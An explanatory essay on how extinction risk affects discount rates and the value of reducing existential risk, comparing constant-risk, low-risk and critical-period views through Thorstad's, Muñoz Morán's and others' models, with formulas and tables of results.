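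The 0.5% has a weak basis. The economist Philip Trammell got it from a quick look at foundations and similar institutions of the past thousand years that were meant to last, and he called the result very tentative. Anders Sandberg similarly estimated that nations have a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year. Outright seizure by a government seems much rarer. In a sample of 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, it happened only in Russia and China, or about 0.05% a year. But Dickens found evidence that about 10% of individual donors stop giving or change their priorities each year, and at that rate extinction risk hardly matters.

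Dickens suspected that improving the estimate of the discount rate might be one of the best uses of charitable money. In the same model, with value drift included, a fund that spent 0.50% a year when 0.70% was correct would do as badly as if it had started with 5% less money. If extinction were the only danger, spending 0.001% when 0.2% was correct would be like losing about 99% of the fund. An accurate estimate of extinction risk would therefore be extremely valuable to an institution that was certain to keep its values forever, but only moderately valuable to a real institution, whose values may drift.

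Economists also disagree about how a fund should respond to a risk that will fall later. Dickens tried a model with a gradually declining discount rate, in which the best initial spending rate was 0.11%, only slightly above the long-run rate of 0.10%. But he also cited a model of Trammell's with distinct states of the world, in which the fund should, under some reasonable settings, spend at the current discount rate. On the critical-period view, that would mean spending 0.2% a year instead of 0.0015%, or 0.70% instead of 0.64% with value drift included. The fund would spend as the constant-risk view recommends for the next two centuries and cut its spending only when the danger had passed. Dickens found both models reasonable and did not choose between them.

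Neither calculation covers a fund that spends its money on preventing extinction. Dickens acknowledged that his model fails in that case, because the spending changes the discount rate. The same problem limits the conclusion that gives *The Paradox of Doom* its title. Growiec and Prettner argue that people who recognise a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in avoiding extinction. Their reasoning holds for ordinary investments with distant benefits, such as a forest or a flood barrier. But a project that lowers the risk also raises the weight on every later year, so its value can't be calculated with fixed weights.

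## What each view implies about the value of reducing risk

To value a project that lowers extinction risk, we have to compare the whole future with the project and the whole future without it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, does this with a simple model that he took from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, humanity faces the same extinction risk, *r*, in each one, and nothing of value happens after extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the future is worth

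*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Thorstad uses 20% a century as his high risk, which is about 0.22% a year. At that risk, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% a century, the upper limit for low risk, it is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. It has a probability of *fr* of preventing extinction. If it does, humanity gains this century, worth *v*, and the future that follows, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth

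*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

and the level of risk cancels out. When the risk is high there is more of it to prevent, but people saved from one disaster will probably soon meet another. A one-tenth cut is worth 0.1*v* on both the low-risk and the constant-risk views. On the constant-risk view it removes two percentage points of risk and protects a future worth five centuries. On the low-risk view it removes a hundredth of a percentage point and protects a future worth a thousand.

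Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. In this model, eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth just one extra century. That is still a lot, because with eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth 80 billion of those years, but a single donor can't cut it that much. A donation that cut the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

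In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad allows that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some work on reducing existential risk. He also sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

A one-tenth cut in risk has the same total benefit on both views, but the benefit comes at very different times. At a risk of 20% a century, 20% of the benefit comes this century and 89% within ten centuries. At 0.1%, the shares are 0.1% and 1%. Someone who cares less about very distant people would therefore value the cut much more on the view that risk stays high.

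### Fractions and percentage points

Halving a risk of 20% may be harder than halving a risk of 2%, so comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points might be fairer. Thorstad shows that this comparison further weakens the case for reducing risk among people who think the risk is high. If *f* now stands for the absolute fall in probability, so that one percentage point is 0.01, the cut is worth *fv*/*r*. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05*v*, and taking one point off a 2% risk is worth ten times as much.

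The right comparison depends on what a given amount of money can achieve. An inspection system that catches half of all attempts to build a dangerous weapon removes half of the risk from that weapon, however many attempts there are. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a study for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán also measures reductions as fractions of the risk. He thinks it realistic for each further cut to remove fewer percentage points than the last.

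A project is worth more on the constant-risk view than on the low-risk view only if the same money would remove more than 200 times as many percentage points of risk. It might, if a high risk meant that people had neglected many cheap precautions.

### Adding a critical period

Suppose instead that the risk is *r* a century for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level, *r*ₗ. The future after the drop is worth *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

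*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is at most *fv*. The second part can be much larger. It equals the probability that the project prevents extinction this century, *fr*, times the chance of then surviving the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, times the value of the safer future after them.

Thorstad calculated the value of a one-tenth cut when the risk during the critical period is 20% a century.

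| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries for the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the table both give 16.)

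Later risk has to be very low because it determines how long the safe period lasts. If it is ten times lower, the safe future, and so the project, is about ten times as valuable. With Shulman's estimate of one in a million per century and two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000*v*.

Reducing risk now is very valuable only if the critical period is short, because humanity must survive all of it. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so they should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better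 to enjoy the time they have.

We can now compare all three views. The table assumes a critical period of two centuries.

| View | Risk this century | Later risk per century | Value of a one-tenth cut | Value of removing 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Critical-period | 20% | 0.1% | 16*v* | 0.08*v* |
| Constant-risk | 20% | 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.0005*v* |

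The critical-period view combines the high present risk of the constant-risk view with the long future of the low-risk view. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth 160 times as much as on either of the other views. It is worth more than on the low-risk view only because there is more risk to remove. Each percentage point removed is worth slightly less than on the low-risk view, because humanity would still have to survive another dangerous century.

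Thorstad says that believing risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If there is a critical period, high later risk does weaken the case, but high present risk does not always do so. If the present risk were 2% a century instead of 20%, cutting it by a tenth would be worth about 2*v* instead of 16*v*. With ten dangerous centuries, the value of the cut rises from 1.7*v* at a risk of 2% per century to 3.9*v* at 10%, then falls to 0.5*v* at 40%, when humanity has little hope of reaching safety. The value is highest when the risk per century is roughly one divided by the number of dangerous centuries.

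### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may contain more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad allows for this by letting the value of a century grow. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. With quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and with cubic growth a thousand times. If the risk is constant, a cut of a fraction *f* in this century's risk is then worth

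- *fv*/*r* with linear growth
- *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² with quadratic growth
- *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ with cubic growth

His figures for a one-tenth cut show how much more growth matters when the risk is low.

| Risk per century | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* | 60.5*v* |
| 2% | 5*v* | 495*v* | 73,505*v* |
| 0.2% | 50*v* | 49,950*v* | 75 million *v* |
| 0.02% | 500*v* | 5 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

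With growth, the most valuable centuries are the distant ones, which humanity is very unlikely to reach if the risk stays high. Reducing risk is therefore worth more on the low-risk view than on the constant-risk view, whereas the two were equal without growth. If growth is linear, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 200 times as much at the low-risk ceiling as at 20%. If growth is cubic, it is worth about ten million times as much. The critical-period view keeps its advantage, since people who survive the dangerous centuries can expect the same growing future as on the low-risk view.

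Cubic growth is a strong assumption because it requires a civilisation to spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, settling every habitable planet it meets. Thorstad doubts that people would keep this up for so long, and points out that demographers expect the human population to shrink. If the risk is high, the expansion would also have to start soon to make much difference.

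Like MacAskill, Thorstad thinks exponential economic growth can't last forever. He adds that wellbeing needn't rise as fast as income. For example, he doesn't think Elon Musk's life is going a million times better than his own, even though Musk is more than a million times richer.

### How long the protection lasts

So far the project has reduced the risk for exactly one century. Protection that lasts longer is worth more, but if the underlying risk is high, it is worth less than one might hope. Thorstad shows that if the risk would otherwise be constant, removing it completely for *N* centuries adds only *N* times *v*. If a project could cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century, it would be worth

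*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth about 0.56*v*, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45*v*. If risk is 0.1% a century, a permanent one-tenth cut is worth 111*v*. Permanent protection is therefore worth more on the low-risk view, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today, or their successors, will still be working in millions of years.

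Muñoz Morán measures time in years, so he can also study protection that lasts less than a century. In one of his examples, the risk is 0.22% a year for a hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. An action that halves the risk for the next five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's, because it has about a 0.6% chance of preventing extinction and the future it protects is worth about 5,000 such years.

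He then compares twenty scenarios that combine four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. The table gives eight of his results, for an action that cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 (about 4 hours) | 0.34 |
| One critical period | 0.0089 (about 3 days) | 54,600 |
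| Two critical periods | 0.0073 (under 3 days) | 44,100 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 (under 5 hours) | 0.56 |

A second critical period lowers the value of reducing risk by only about a fifth, because humanity will probably survive that one too. If risk declines gradually, reducing it is hardly more valuable than if risk stays constant, because in the case considered the decline is so slow that it adds little to humanity's expected lifespan. The critical-period view therefore requires risk to fall sharply, but not to stay low forever after the first critical period.

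Reducing risk for longer brings diminishing returns. With constant risk and constant value, extending protection from one year to fifty makes an action 47 times as valuable, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. If there are two critical periods, 2,000 years of protection covers both, which makes the action worth more than if there were only one. Muñoz Morán hypothesizes that few actions reduce risk for more than about fifty years.

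### Could preventing a disaster merely postpone extinction?

A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* objected that preventing a disaster may only delay extinction. With ten billion people alive, a project that delays extinction by one second adds just 317 years of human life in total, however long the future might have been. The commenter had seen no empirical estimates of how much anyone's work raises the chance of an astronomically valuable future.

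In a sense, preventing extinction in the model already means postponing it, because humanity survives this century's disaster and then faces the usual risk in the next one. The average delay is five centuries on the constant-risk view, a thousand centuries on the low-risk view, and about 800 centuries on the critical-period view with two dangerous centuries.

These long delays depend on the assumption that people who have just escaped a disaster are in no more danger than anyone else, which may be false. If diplomats stop a nuclear war but the quarrel behind it continues, the same war may break out ten years later. If every disaster a project prevented were certain to return after a decade, a one-tenth cut would be worth 0.002*v* on the critical-period view instead of 16*v*, or about one eight-thousandth as much.

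The objection is strongest against temporary protection from a state risk, such as missiles that stay ready to launch. It is weaker for a step risk, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, which happens only once. Anyone who relies on the large figures for the critical-period view should therefore be able to explain why the danger, once prevented, won't come back.

The value of reducing risk also depends on what other people would have done. Muñoz Morán imagines an action that reduces risk for ten years, which somebody else would have taken in the fifth year if nobody had taken it in the first. Most of those ten years of protection might then have happened anyway, and he leaves open how to count them.

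### Deciding without knowing which view is true

Aird thought that people could agree on the importance of reducing risk without agreeing that the critical-period view is true. In his comments on Dickens's essay, he gave a 5–90% chance that people like Ord are basically right, and he also found the low-risk view very plausible. But he thought that even this much belief in a critical period made the expected value of reducing risk very high, provided that there are workable ways to reduce it that people wouldn't adopt anyway.

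The model supports him if we compare one-tenth cuts in risk. Suppose someone gives the critical-period view only a 5% chance. The cut is worth 16*v* if that view is true and 0.1*v* if either the low-risk or the constant-risk view is, so it doesn't matter how the person divides the other 95% between those two. The cut's expected value is about 0.9*v*, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the critical-period view. Even at a probability of 0.6%, that view would account for half of the expected value.

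Dickens replied that Aird's conclusion didn't follow, because a higher risk may make reducing it less valuable. He cited *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (Ng 2016), which found that an increase in the probability of extinction can either raise or lower our willingness to reduce it. Ng considers the owner of a house that may burn down. If a fire becomes more likely, the owner will want to spend less on interior decoration and, it seems, more on clearing a firebreak. But if fires of the same size threaten the house every year, a firebreak that lasts one summer won't save it for long. The owner has a much better reason to pay for it if this is the only dangerous summer.

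In his answer, Aird similarly thought that work on extinction risk is most valuable when the risk is unusually high now and will be low later, because the work is urgent and humanity will probably last a long time if it succeeds. He thought the case is much weaker if new dangers keep appearing and today's work does nothing about them. If the risk is always low, he thought the work could still be worthwhile, but he would lean more towards investing money or building a movement than working on the risks immediately.

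So Dickens's objection is correct about the constant-risk view but doesn't refute Aird's argument, which depends on the chance that the risk will fall. Dickens also mentioned good arguments, discussed in the same paper, that lowering the discount rate matters more than raising consumption. Since extinction risk is part of that rate, this supports Aird's argument.

A better objection to Aird's argument is that the 160-fold advantage of the critical-period view disappears when we compare reductions in risk of the same number of percentage points. Someone who thinks a given amount of money reduces risk by the same number of percentage points under each view should give most weight to the chance that *later* risk is low, whether or not there is a critical period first.

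### Tiny probabilities

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models a civilisation whose value grows cubically as it spreads through space, allowing for uncertainty about the yearly risk of losing everything. He finds a strong case for trying to influence the distant future if we maximise expected value, but on some assumptions that case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits.

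Under Thorstad's formula for cubic growth, even a tiny chance that risk is low can account for most of the expected value of reducing it. Suppose someone is almost certain that the risk will stay at 20% a century, but assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a constant risk of 0.1% a century. A one-tenth cut is worth 60.5*v* in the first case and about 600 million *v* in the second. Its expected value is about 660*v*, of which roughly 600*v* comes from the one-in-a-million possibility.

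Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a short critical period followed by very low risk can make the expected value astronomical. That chance would not be enough in his basic table, where the cut in risk is worth only 16*v* if the critical-period view is true. Even with Shulman's much lower later risk and no growth, the critical-period view would need a probability of at least 1 in 160,000 to contribute as much to the expected value as the other two views.

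He replies to the argument from small chances that a probability of 1 in 100,000 still divides the expected value by 100,000, and other doubts may divide it again. The future may turn out bad, or the correct moral theory may give less weight to people who don't yet exist. Even if the best work on the distant future started out 10^15 times as valuable as the best work on present problems, several doubts together might cancel that advantage. He adds that it matters which kind of critical period we find possible, because the future is worth much less if the risk falls for a while but keeps rising again than if it stays low for good.

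Thorstad also denies that we can assign a one-in-a-million probability to a lasting fall in risk without an argument. He finds such a fall so surprising that he might put its chance below one in a billion if nobody could explain why it should happen. But people have proposed several possible causes, and the objections to them don't justify a probability that low.

The value of reducing risk also depends on whether tiny probabilities should guide our decisions. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it ranks even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a modest benefit that is certain. Rethink Priorities argues that anyone who relied only on the AI-centred case for reducing existential risk would have to let probabilities below 1% guide their decisions, and might need a fanatical theory. Some other theories of choice give more weight to avoiding risk, or less weight to very small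 probabilities, and would support reducing existential risk less strongly.

The worry about fanaticism is much more serious at a probability of one in a million than at 5%. People insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and this isn't usually considered fanatical. Aird's range starts at 5%, so his argument doesn't need a fanatical theory to justify taking the critical-period view seriously.

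But an individual donor's contribution also has only a small chance of making any difference. If the risk is 20% and a donation reduces it by a trillionth of its size, the donation has one chance in five trillion of preventing extinction. It will almost certainly achieve nothing on either view, but its expected value is nearly 130 years of human life on the critical-period view, with a later risk of 0.1% a century, and ten months on the constant-risk view.
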